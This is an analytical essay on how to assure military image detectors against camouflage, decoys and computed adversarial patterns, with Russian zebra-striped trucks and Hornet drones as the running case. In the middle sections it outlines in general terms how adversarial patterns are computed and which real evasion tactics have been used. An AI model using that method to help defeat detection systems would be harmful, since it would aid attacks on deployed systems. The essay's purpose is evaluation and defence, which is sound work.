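# Natural variation and deliberate attack in military AI threat models: where the line falls and which claim covers the cases between

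## Two kinds of evidence and the cases that fit neither

Armed forces use machine learning for tasks such as picking out vehicles in drone video. Before such a system enters service, somebody has to judge how often it will fail, usually from two kinds of evidence: tests on a random sample of ordinary conditions, and tests against attacks that specialists design to break the model. Camouflage, attacks timed for bad weather and new enemy equipment fit neither kind neatly, because an enemy chooses them but they look like ordinary variation in the data that reaches the system. A simple example is the black-and-white stripes that appeared on Russian trucks in late May 2026.

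### The striped trucks

The only observations of the painted trucks are photographs on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identifies Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks painted in two patterns, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and the other of swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covers most outer surfaces, including the wheels and tyres. In some cases it may just be white brushed over the standard dark green. The photographs don't show how many trucks have been painted.

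The paint's purpose is inferred, though the inference is well supported. Pro-Russian military bloggers described the paint as an attempt to confuse the guidance of Ukrainian drones, and one of them named the Hornet, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 report. The Hornet is a small fixed-wing attack drone from the American company Perennial Autonomy, and Ukrainian units were using it that spring to hit supply trucks far behind the front. James Patton Rogers, who studies drone warfare at Cornell University, told France 24 that the aim was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting". The British artist Norman Wilkinson had a similar idea in 1917, when he devised "dazzle" paint, which made it harder for a submarine crew to judge a ship's speed and heading.

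Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, explained the mechanism in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a note from his Radionavigation Lab. He said the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution," meaning that to the classifier they no longer resemble the images it learned from. This is a sound account of how image classifiers behave in general, but he cited no trial with a Hornet.

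Others doubted that the paint works at all. The Russian blogger Kirill Fedorov objected in Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) that people control the drones and can easily recognise a striped truck. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* quotes a spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-innovation platform, as saying that strikes are "always authorized by a human". In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps said that the drone can recognise and engage a target by itself, but that the unit's policy leaves the decision to the operator.

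The objection is weakened by the software's influence on what the operator looks at. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) describes an operator who receives on-screen prompts about detected targets and picks one. If the software raises no prompt for a striped truck, an operator supervising several drones may never look at the truck. Newdick also supposes that the paint is meant for the search phase, not the final dive. Ukraine also relies heavily on the software. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

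A second doubt concerns thermal cameras. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that dazzle paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat, since stripes do not change how a truck looks in infrared. Her point may hold for drones in general but not for most Hornets. Shumlianskyi, working partly from Russian analyses of wreckage, lists two daytime cameras and mentions a thermal one only as an experiment that Russian sources began reporting in early spring 2026. But Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry includes heat signatures among the cues its mid-range strike systems use to tell real equipment from decoys. It remains unclear which Hornets carry which camera.

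The reports that AI still recognises the trucks go back to a Russian Telegram channel, "Two Majors", which Charter 97 cites. The channel described an experiment in which the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok easily identified the truck and noticed its camouflage. But these are general-purpose models running in data centres, so their success is poor evidence about whatever recognition software fits on a 15-kilogram drone. The channel offered only an assertion about the Hornet itself. None of these accounts includes footage or a measured test of a Hornet searching for a striped truck, so the effect of the paint is unknown.

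That ignorance is of interest to anyone who has to approve a detector. For the approver's side, the stripes are a countermeasure, meaning anything an enemy does to reduce a system's effect. The approver would have needed to know beforehand how well the detector would work against them, and neither of the usual tests would have shown that.

### What a detector does with an image

A detector of this kind is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes an image as a grid of pixel values and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a label, such as "truck", and a score, usually between 0 and 1. The developers set a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. During training, the developers run the network on a large collection of human-labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers until the boxes and scores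 agree with the labels.

This procedure does not restrict the network to the features a person would consider essential to a truck. Euromaidan Press summarises an explanation by Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who listed shape, texture, markings and colour patterns among the things such models learn. If nearly every Russian truck in the training images is dark green, dark green can contribute to the score. In an invented example, a plain KAMAZ scores 0.9, the same truck in stripes scores 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. The striped truck then gets no box, even though it is in full view of the camera.

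Engineers call the general problem distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Snow, a new camera or a different country can cause it. An out-of-distribution input, which is what Humphreys had in mind, is a single input unlike those in the training data.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, measured how much a change of appearance reduces a detector's performance. They trained the detector on pictures of 15 classes of uncamouflaged military vehicle and tested it on real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting and multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor. Performance fell substantially. When they used image-generating models to add artificial camouflage to the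 training pictures, the detector's mean average precision (a standard score from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false detections) rose by 20.1 points on foliage and 14.4 on netting. New training pictures cannot reveal the parts of a vehicle that camouflage hides, so a good part of the original loss must have come from the detector's unfamiliarity with camouflaged vehicles. The figures do not apply directly to drones, because the photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground and the detector had only 24 real training images per class.

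The paper also shows how unsettled the vocabulary is. Stein and colleagues contrast their subject with "naturally occurring" shifts, because soldiers apply camouflage on purpose. A few pages earlier they call camouflage "a natural, real-world instance of information dropping", meaning that it removes visual cues. Both descriptions are reasonable, so an approver who classifies conditions as "natural" or "adversarial" could put the same camouflage net in either category.

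An adversarial example is an input computed to make a model err. In the basic method, the attacker has a copy of the model and calculates how its score for "truck" would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The attacker then shifts each pixel slightly in whichever direction lowers the score, and repeats both steps until the score drops below the threshold. To make a pattern that works outdoors, the attacker averages the calculation over many distances, viewing angles and lighting conditions, and prints or paints the result.

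Early patterns of this sort often looked like coloured static, but newer ones can look more natural. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) presents computer-generated camouflage that blends a vehicle into grass, trees or buildings while preserving its structure. An observer could easily mistake the result for ordinary military paint. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how the pattern was made.

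### What a random sample supports

The first kind of evidence supports what may be called the natural claim: the system fails no more than a given share of the time under conditions that occur without regard to its weaknesses. The reasoning is elementary statistics. Let *p* be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a detector goes through 300 trials without a failure. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that record, set the chance equal to 5%:

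(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 clean trials in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. When the failure rate is small, the bound after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is known as the rule of three. A bound of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

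"Independent" covers two requirements here, and testers tend to check only the first. The trials must be independent of each other, so 300 frames from one pass over one convoy are closer to one trial than to 300. The second requirement, which matters more for military use, is that the trial conditions be drawn as they will occur in use, independently of the system's weaknesses. Testers try to meet it by listing the conditions a system will meet in use and the expected frequency of each, which is called an operational profile, and then sampling conditions in those proportions.

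Weather mostly satisfies this second requirement when nobody is exploiting it, because fog does not become more common when a detector handles it badly. Paint fails the requirement because the worse the detector does on stripes, the more reason the enemy has to paint them on trucks. Suppose a detector misses 1% of plain trucks and 60% of striped ones (these numbers are also invented). With no striped trucks on the road, it misses 1% overall. If the enemy paints stripes on a fifth of the fleet, it misses 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60%, or 12.8%. The original 300 trials and the arithmetic were sound, but the enemy changed the proportion of striped trucks.

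More trials of the same kind would not help, because three thousand clean trials on plain trucks would tighten the bound for plain trucks but would not change the 60%.

### What a worst-case test supports

The adversarial claim drops frequencies altogether. It is the statement that a system keeps a given level of performance against any action within a stated set of enemy actions. If *A* is the set and *R*(*a*) is the system's performance when the enemy takes action *a*, the claim is that

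min *R*(*a*) ≥ *r*, taken over every *a* in *A*,

where *r* is the level promised. For instance: the detector finds at least 80% of trucks, whatever pattern the enemy prints on a roof panel of up to one square metre. How likely the enemy is to print any particular pattern makes no difference, since the claim concerns the worst one. A detector can pass a random-sample test with a 1% failure rate and still have a minimum of zero, if one very effective pattern exists that no ordinary truck happens to carry.

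The set *A* comes from a threat model, a statement of what an enemy wants, knows, can do and can afford. Much of this is clear for the trucks. The Russian crews want to drive past without being recognised, they can repaint any outer surface, and Marijan described the method as quick and cheap. What they know is less certain. Russian forces have captured and dismantled Hornets but did not obtain the software, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. If that is so, they could not have run the pixel-by-pixel calculation on the Hornet's own model. They could have run it on a publicly available detector and hoped that the pattern would also fool the Hornet, which sometimes works. No account of the trucks reports this, and the pattern's close resemblance to the ship paint of 1917 suggests a simpler origin.

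Testing an adversarial claim means searching for the lowest detection rate an attacker could cause, and a search can stop too early. If a test team's algorithm finds a pattern that cuts detection to 40%, the true minimum is 40% or lower. A search that finds nothing harmful shows only that this algorithm found nothing in the computing time it had. For some simple sets of changes, such as all pixel changes below a fixed size, a mathematical proof can sometimes replace the search. The set of all possible paint on any surface of a truck, seen from any angle, is much harder to describe, let alone search completely.

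### Joining the two claims

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its conclusion might be that a detector is good enough to propose targets to an operator on supply roads in daylight. The conclusion rests on claims that would make it true, and each claim rests on tests. The simplest version has two branches, one for the natural claim and its random sample, and one for the adversarial claim and its attack tests.

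The conclusion also requires that every condition that matters in use fall under one claim or the other, a premise that such a case can easily leave unstated. This premise can be false even when both branches of the case are sound. It is most doubtful for enemy-chosen conditions, which an enemy creates or selects from those that occur naturally, and which resemble ordinary variation in the system's inputs. Testers of ordinary performance may leave these conditions out because an enemy causes or chooses them, and attack specialists may leave them out because they involve no attack on the model in the technical sense.

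An approval signed in April 2026 for a detector like the Hornet's could have included well-supported natural and adversarial claims and still given no estimate of the share of zebra-striped Russian trucks the detector would miss. The first reports of the stripes date from late May, so a random sample of trucks from the months before the approval would have contained none. The natural claim could be true of the sampled trucks without providing an estimate for striped ones. The attack tests would not have filled the gap, because no attack algorithm is known to have produced the stripes, and a set of enemy actions limited to printed panels would exclude paint over a whole vehicle. If the approver had broadened the set to include any paint scheme, the adversarial claim would have covered the stripes on paper, but a search for computed patterns might never have tried plain stripes painted with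 a brush.

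## Deciding whether a condition counts as natural or as an attack

Even an approver who had anticipated the striped trucks would have had to decide whether to treat the stripes as natural variation or as an attack. Specialists use at least five rules for that decision, often without stating them. Under all of them, dust blowing across a road counts as natural variation and a pattern that an engineer has optimised to fool the detector counts as an attack, but the classification of most cases in between depends on which rule is used.

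### Five tests and eight conditions

Each rule comes down to one question:

- Intent: did someone create or choose the condition in order to hinder whoever is looking?
- Computation: did someone calculate it against a model?
- Knowledge: did the enemy know about this particular system and act on that knowledge?
- Same input: could the sensor have received the same input with no enemy trying to mislead it?
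- Frequency: does the condition become more common once the enemy learns that the system handles it badly?

A "yes" means "attack" under every test except the same-input test, where it means "natural".

Classifying the eight conditions requires a few assumptions. Wind raises the dust. The green paint is the standard colour of the enemy's trucks, and the net is an ordinary military one that a crew hangs over a parked vehicle. A commander waits for fog before sending vehicles forward. The new vehicle does not appear in any training image, and its designers were thinking about cargo and engines. The decoy is an inflatable tank meant to draw fire. The stripes are those on the Russian trucks. An engineer optimised the printed pattern against the detector under approval.

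| Condition | Intent | Computation | Knowledge | Same input | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust haze | Natural | Natural | Natural | Natural | Natural |
| Standard green paint | Attack | Natural | Natural | Natural | Natural |
| Netting over a vehicle | Attack | Natural | Unclear | Unclear | Attack |
| Assault timed for fog | Attack | Natural | Unclear | Natural | Attack |
| New vehicle type | Natural | Natural | Natural | Natural | Unclear |
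| Inflatable decoy | Attack | Natural | Unclear | Natural | Attack |
| Striped paint | Attack | Natural | Unclear | Unclear | Attack |
| Printed pattern | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |

"Unclear" means that the answer depends on a fact or definition that the test leaves open. Some entries are judgements, and a reader could fairly change one or two, but it would be hard to change enough to make the columns agree. Six of the eight conditions are attacks under the intent test and one is under the computation test, so two competent people could write very different approvals for the same detector while both believing they had covered "attacks".

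### Intention

Engineers who study why systems fail in service have long sorted failures by intention. They call the cause of an error a fault and separate natural faults, which arise without human participation, from human-made ones. They divide the human-made faults by objective. A fault is malicious if somebody introduced it to harm the system. Otherwise it is non-malicious, even if it resulted from a deliberate decision, as when an operator knowingly skips a procedure to save time.

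This scheme deals sensibly with the new vehicle, whose designers made deliberate choices without considering detectors. Green paint is harder to classify because armies chose it to hide vehicles from people, long before anyone used neural networks to find them. The paint is malicious if malice means wanting to hide from any observer, but not if it means wanting to harm this particular system. The table uses the looser definition because, under the stricter one, a crew that hung up a net out of habit and defeated the detector would not count as having attacked it.

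Some definitions in machine-learning security also refer to intention, but others do not. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) current taxonomy of attacks, defines an integrity violation as "deliberate interference" that forces a system to misperform. Its glossary, however, defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that makes a model err, without mentioning purpose. The fog assault is deliberate, but the commander has modified nothing. A striped truck arguably meets both definitions. It also fits the glossary's entry for out-of-distribution data, which covers data collected at a different time, and possibly under different conditions, than the training data. Since NIST leaves failures outside adversarial use to other documents, a reader who classifies the stripes as "out-of-distribution" might never look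 for them among the attacks.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted a broader definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. What matters, they wrote, is "that an adversary supplied it". More than fifty papers had defended models against tiny changes to randomly chosen images, but they could not find one real product for which an attacker would have to keep the change too small to notice. Under their definition, a net hung to defeat a detector is an adversarial example, and so is the printed pattern.

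Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state a realistic threat model, including whether the attacker moves before or after the defender. They also describe a restriction that malware writers face, which is that they can change the malware in any way so long as it still does its job. The main restriction on a truck crew is similar. The crew can cover the truck with anything that still lets it drive and carry its load, including nets, mud and stripes. This allows far more options than small changes to a photograph.

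Intention has two weaknesses as a way of sorting conditions for approval. The approver usually has to infer it, as with the stripes. It also makes no difference to the statistics. The army's reasons for choosing green do not invalidate an estimate based on a random sample of green trucks, because nearly all the trucks were green before the detector existed.

### Computation and knowledge

Other specialists keep the word "adversarial" for attacks that somebody computes. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines whether an enemy could realistically use such attacks to hide a valuable vehicle from American military AI. It concludes that this would be difficult and that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective "nonadversarial techniques".

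Zhang and colleagues define adversarial attacks as "AI-based techniques designed to fool classifiers". Under this definition, ordinary nets and paint are nonadversarial because they use no AI. Parking behind a hill to stay in a radar's shadow is also nonadversarial, as is adding static to a voice message, which the researchers treat as a traditional alternative to a computed attack. The boundary is not quite firm, because they count decoys as adversarial attacks in a note. But they generally classify a countermeasure by how it was made, so one that an enemy chose can still count as nonadversarial.

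That usage is reasonable in a study of whether computed attacks are worth the enemy's effort, but it becomes dangerous if an approver takes "nonadversarial" to mean "natural". RAND found that computed patterns are less of a threat than academic papers imply, partly because the enemy has better options. If those options include camouflage, the finding is a reason to test camouflage more thoroughly. The first half of the finding has spread more widely than the second. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the report for the view that attacks from the academic literature may fail in real-world situations.

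Known cases support the idea that real attackers prefer crude methods. NIST describes more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face-recognition service ID.me in the second half of 2020, in which people wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. US prosecutors say a man later used wigs to get false driving licences past the same service. Researchers who examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring images. NIST classes all of these as evasion attacks, but the computation test would count few of them, if any.

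The record is similar for software that detects network intruders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, the quantities used in the pixel-by-pixel calculation described earlier. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a successful evasion may leave no trace and an army has more money and patience than most fraudsters. Still, officials who treated only computed inputs as attacks when approving a system would have missed the wigs.

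Gilmer and colleagues explain the preference using the example of a stop sign. Researchers had shown that carefully designed stickers could make a classifier misread one, but anybody who wanted to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Both methods work from every angle and in any light, and require no knowledge of machine learning.

The knowledge test fails in a different way, returning "unclear" for four of the conditions on which the approver most needs an answer. To classify fog, for example, the approver would have to know whether a commander waited for it because sentries cannot see in it, because a captured manual says the detector works poorly in fog, or for both reasons.

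An attacker's knowledge of the system also comes in degrees. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has little or none, and grey-box if it is anywhere in between. The Russian painters apparently knew that Hornets use image recognition but did not have the software. Whether that counts as knowing "this system" depends on the definition.

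How much an attacker knows about a model also doesn't reliably predict the damage. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy by 65 percentage points with full knowledge of it and by 55 with none. Gilmer and colleagues used a cruder method on a model that was then the best at resisting small changes to pictures of handwritten digits. They drew a line across the picture at a random angle and checked the model's answer. The median number of tries before it made a mistake was six.

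### The same input without an enemy

Wind can knock down a stop sign, just as an attacker can. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign whatever the cause, and with pedestrians wearing shirts that have road signs printed on them. For the car's engineer, this is a good argument for ignoring the cause, because the system should handle any input that can arise without an enemy.

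The argument is less useful for estimating how often the system will fail, because a condition that could arise by chance may arise more often when an adversary seeks it out. A photograph of a truck in fog looks the same whether the driver happened to meet fog or the commander waited three days for it. But if the detector works badly in fog, a commander who waits for fog will produce many more such photographs than chance would.

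Gilmer and colleagues describe a very simple version of this, called the test set attack. The attacker submits an ordinary, unaltered input and hopes the model gets it wrong, or keeps submitting such inputs until it does. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable because each made some errors on its test set. The fog assault is a better-informed version of the same attack. A low failure rate also gives little protection against an attacker who can search for failures. On one artificial data set, some of the same researchers had shown that a powerful attacker could reliably find errors in a model that failed less than once in 100 million random trials. They cautioned that nobody had established such a tight relation for real images.

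The oddest entry in the table is the inflatable tank, which the same-input test classes as natural if it is a good copy. The camera then receives the same picture that a real tank would give, and real tanks appear without anybody trying to deceive the camera. But a random sample of real tanks, however large, can't show how often the detector will mistake a decoy for a tank. The same-input test misses this difference because it compares only inputs, and here the correct label has changed. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Russia has tried an even cheaper kind of decoy by painting the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to attract missiles.

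Whether nets and stripes count as natural depends on how closely an innocent case has to match them. A lorry under a farmer's shade netting looks something like a tank under a military net, and a safari park might paint a truck with zebra stripes. With enough imagination, one could find an innocent origin for almost any input, so the test excludes very little.

### Frequency

Applying the frequency test means judging whether a condition would appear in a larger share of encounters because the system handles it badly. This judgement does not require a theory of the enemy's motives.

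The theory behind it comes from a civilian problem. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If an admissions office chose pupils by the number of books at home, the measure would soon stop working, because parents can fill an attic with unread books. These parents break no rule and mean the school no harm, but are responding to a classifier they know about in the easiest way.

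The researchers model this as a game with two moves. First, a player called Jury publishes a classifier. Then a player called Contestant, who knows the classifier, may change his features at a cost. Contestant receives 1 if the classifier accepts him and −1 if it rejects him, so he gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance. He changes his features if he can gain acceptance at a cost of less than 2, and otherwise leaves them as they are.

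Trucks and drones differ from schools in one important way. A school and a good pupil both gain when the school admits the pupil, whereas the crew of a truck and the operator of a drone have no such common interest. But the comparison of cost with benefit carries over. Let *m*₀ be the detector's miss rate on plain trucks and *m*₁ its miss rate on striped ones. Suppose that a truck meets one drone during the life of its paint, that a detected truck is lost, and that the truck and its load are worth *V*. If the paint costs *k*, it pays for itself when

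(*m*₁ − *m*₀) × *V* > *k*.

If a truck costs $100,000 and the paint for stripes costs $200 (both invented figures), the stripes must raise the miss rate by more than 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. A redesign that added $30,000 to the price of each truck would have to raise it by more than 30 points. Cheap conditions therefore closely match a detector's weaknesses, while expensive ones match them only loosely or after years of delay. For this reason, the table lists stripes as "attack" and the new vehicle as "unclear".

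The main argument for the frequency test is that it checks the assumption a random sample depends on. The estimate goes wrong when the enemy raises *q*, the share of encounters that involve a condition, and *e*, the system's failure rate under that condition, is high. This happened with the invented fleet whose owner striped a fifth of its trucks. The intent and computation tests check for a motive and a method, neither of which affects the calculation.

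Gilmer and colleagues reach a compatible result by arguing that any procedure an attacker follows without regard to the defender's model "ultimately defines a distribution over inputs". A defender can collect samples from that distribution and train on them. If the procedure depends on the model, there is no fixed distribution to sample. Green paint comes from a procedure that doesn't depend on the detector, so a random sample can represent it, whatever the army's reasons for choosing it.

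The test also distinguishes the share of hours in a month that are foggy, which does not depend on the detector, from the share of assaults that take place in fog, which may depend on it heavily. Testers who took the first figure from weather records and used it for the second would underestimate the failure rate during assaults.

One objection is that the test requires a forecast. On the day of approval, the enemy has usually not yet met the system, so nobody can observe a response to it. Keeping the system's weaknesses secret may not prevent a response. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust defence, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. A supply unit learns this way when it notices which of its trucks come back, though it may draw the wrong conclusion. Whoever painted the stripes, for instance, may be responding to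 a weakness that the Hornet doesn't have. Such a mistaken response changes *q* but does little harm, because *e* is low.

The objection is serious, but the forecast need not be very precise. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how hard it is for spammers to change their messages. They allowed for errors in the estimate and for more or less gaming than their theory predicted. Their classifier was still more accurate than a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming. This is only modestly encouraging, because modelled spammers are easier to predict than an army.

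An approver can also ask how large an enemy response would have to be to change the decision. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison, in which a model hardened against a certain attack was worth having only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The invented detector misses 1% of plain trucks and 60% of striped ones. If the approver can accept missing 5% overall, striped trucks can make up at most 4/59 of the traffic, or about 6.8%. The approver then has to judge only whether the enemy could paint more than about one truck in fifteen, not predict how many it will paint. The enemy plainly could, since each truck takes only a bucket of white paint.

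Developers have a harder task than approvers because they must choose a classifier that will still work after the enemy adapts to it, while an approver only needs to judge the enemy's likely responses to one finished detector. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for choosing such a classifier under some cost functions, but proved that in general finding even a good approximation is NP-hard, which means that specialists expect no efficient method to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method can find even a classifier that small changes would not improve.

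None of this helps with a countermeasure that nobody has thought of, because the arithmetic needs a list of conditions.

The other objection is that armies used standard camouflage, such as nets over vehicles, before anybody built the detector, so it seems strange to call netting a response to it. It may seem stranger that the frequency test puts green paint, which armies adopted for concealment, in the same class as dust.

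Applying the test to a condition's rate solves this problem. The share of vehicles under nets when testers took their sample was not a response to the new detector, and the sample can represent it. A later increase may well be a response. Nearly every truck is already painted green, so green paint can hardly become more common, but it can become less common. RFE/RL names forest green and the painted "Z" of the Russian invasion as cues that a recognition system would probably learn, and a crew that suspects this has a reason to cover both. If crews do so, the share of plain green trucks falls as the share of striped ones rises, and the failure rate goes up even though the detector handles green well.

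The frequency test takes more work than the other four because the approver can no longer just record netting as natural, but must also record its rate in the sample and decide what would count as a departure from that rate. Somebody will need this information later to notice that the enemy has changed its habits. The frequency test is the best of the five for deciding whether an observed rate can be trusted, but a "yes" does not by itself settle which claim should cover the condition.

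### Four degrees of adaptation

When the enemy does respond to weaknesses, how quickly test results go out of date depends partly on whose weaknesses they are. A crew that hides from everybody behaves differently from one that hides from a particular piece of software. It helps to distinguish four degrees of response.

At the lowest level there is no adaptation. Wind raises the same amount of dust whether or not anyone is watching the road. The new vehicle also belongs at this level if its designers were thinking only about cargo and engines.

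Some enemy adaptations work against all observers. Green paint, nets, fog and inflatable tanks work on human eyes as well as on cameras, and an enemy would use them against an army with no AI. They hinder a new detector to the extent that it shares other observers' weaknesses. Deploying the detector might not change the enemy's habits much, although a general increase in surveillance probably would.

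A third degree is adaptation against machine recognition in general. Its clearest sign is a measure that leaves the object obvious to a person. Todd Humphreys, the Texas engineer who explained the effect of the stripes, told RFE/RL that a human can easily detect the disguise. In 2023, photographs showed Russian aircraft with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Both measures require only a general idea of how image classifiers work, not a copy of the opponent's software.

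China's armed forces teach this as doctrine. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes training in "counter-AI warfare", in which troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an opponent's AI misidentifies them. The methods include coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle's signature, including its engine vibration. Chinese companies sell equipment for this, such as full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remotely controlled moving parts.

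The doctrine does not always make the degree easy to identify. In an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground, one side set out decoy guns and false unit signatures. The other side fired on them, gave away its positions and lost more than half its fire units. Defense One reports that the decoys tricked both sensors and AI-assisted targeting. Decoy guns have also fooled human gunners, so the exercise does not show that the deception depended on the AI.

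The highest degree is adaptation against this particular model, and the standard example is the printed pattern. An engineer with a copy of the detector can compute one. An enemy without a copy can approach the same result by trial and error, if it can see which vehicles the system finds and keep whatever seems to work. If somebody computes a pattern on a public detector and hopes it will also work on this one, the pattern counts as adaptation against machines in general until the enemy starts correcting it from results.

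The degree describes the enemy's choice, not the object, so the same net can move up the scale. A crew may hang it as the manual prescribes, drape it to break up the outline that image classifiers rely on, or rearrange it after each strike until the strikes stop. A photograph of the net may not show which the crew did.

The degrees also differ in how long a repair lasts. Developers can train a detector on standard nets and expect it to keep working, because the enemy did not choose the nets with that detector in mind. A repair for stripes lasts less time. Humphreys estimated that a classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of dazzle paint, after which the Russians could change the pattern and make retraining necessary again. A spokesperson for Ukraine's Brave1 platform told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously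 adapting too.

The developers also can't escape the cycle by making the detector accept anything roughly truck-shaped. Geert De Cubber, a Belgian robotics specialist, gave the example of a system trained on military buses. Nobody would want it to detect school buses too. If the enemy adapts to the model itself, retraining may win some time because it replaces the model the enemy has studied. But if the enemy can compute a new pattern after each update, images of the old pattern will be of limited use in preparing for the next one.

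## What current test rules assign to each side

After an approver decides how to classify a net or a striped truck, somebody still has to test the detector against it. The US military divides this work between operational testing, in which trained troops use a system under realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how well a weapon defeats its target. Live fire testing now also covers attacks on software. An American buyer of a detector like the Hornet's would have to follow these rules, though they do not bind Ukrainian units. The rules make it fairly clear who tests dust and who tests computed patterns, but for camouflage and decoys the answer often depends on how a tester interprets a single word.

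### The manual for AI systems

The most specific rules are in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It distinguishes four data sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second, and measure the finished model on the third, which they share with the testers. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves, and none of its examples may appear in the other three.

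The independent set must represent real operations and include both familiar and out-of-distribution examples. These examples are meant to show "robustness to diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions". Snow on a road that the developers photographed only in summer plainly qualifies. A striped truck could qualify too, because new paint is a change in operational conditions. But the passage does not mention an enemy, and a tester could satisfy it with only snow, dust and unfamiliar terrain.

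The manual also sets no proportion for the out-of-distribution examples and no method for combining their results with the rest. Suppose a test set has 900 ordinary images and 100 unusual ones, and the detector misses 1% of the trucks in the ordinary images. If the unusual images show striped trucks and it misses 60% of them, its overall miss rate is 6.9%. If they show trucks in light snow and it misses 5%, the overall rate is 1.4%. The first figure estimates the miss rate in the field only if about a tenth of the trucks there are striped, and the second only if about a tenth are in light snow. Testers could avoid this problem by reporting a separate result for each condition, which the manual neither requires nor forbids.

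It suggests two ways of judging whether the test data are adequate. One is to measure how much they differ from the training data, but a tester could again produce that difference with snow alone. The other is to compare the combinations of features in the data with those in the operational environment. A tester could then find, for instance, that the data contain no nets at dusk, but only if somebody had already listed nets as part of the environment.

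Under a separate paragraph, live fire tests must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Data poisoning means tampering with the data used to train or test a model, and interrogation means querying a system to get information from it. The glossary has no entry for counter-AI techniques, although the Chinese training in "counter-AI warfare" described earlier includes coatings and false heat signatures.

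The glossary term most relevant to camouflage is "evasion", defined as "a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive AI systems" to get around their intended function or make their results inaccurate. Its listed purposes include "fooling automated detection systems". If the stripes have the purpose the Russian bloggers claim, they fit this definition, as does an inflatable tank that a unit sets out to fool drones. However, the manual does not mention nets, paint or decoys, so a tester has to infer that the definition covers them.

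The definition also depends on intent, so it may not cover a camouflage net that a crew hangs to hide from everyone. The phrase "manipulate or deceive" also fits poorly when a crew waits for fog.

A tester from computer security would probably read "evasion" narrowly. The other terms in the list all come from that field, where evasion usually means feeding a model inputs that somebody has altered to fool it. The next line of the manual supports a broader reading, which could include nets and paint because they change what the sensor receives. It tells live fire testers to consider weaknesses in a system's "sensing capabilities" as well as in its data and model.

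The broader reading fits the text better, but the glossary is too loosely drafted to settle it. The glossary defines "extraction" as retrieving information or features from data using AI techniques, which describes ordinary data analysis rather than an attack. Its definition of "interrogation" would cover any question a user types into a chatbot. The broad entry for evasion is therefore weak evidence that the drafters had nets in mind.

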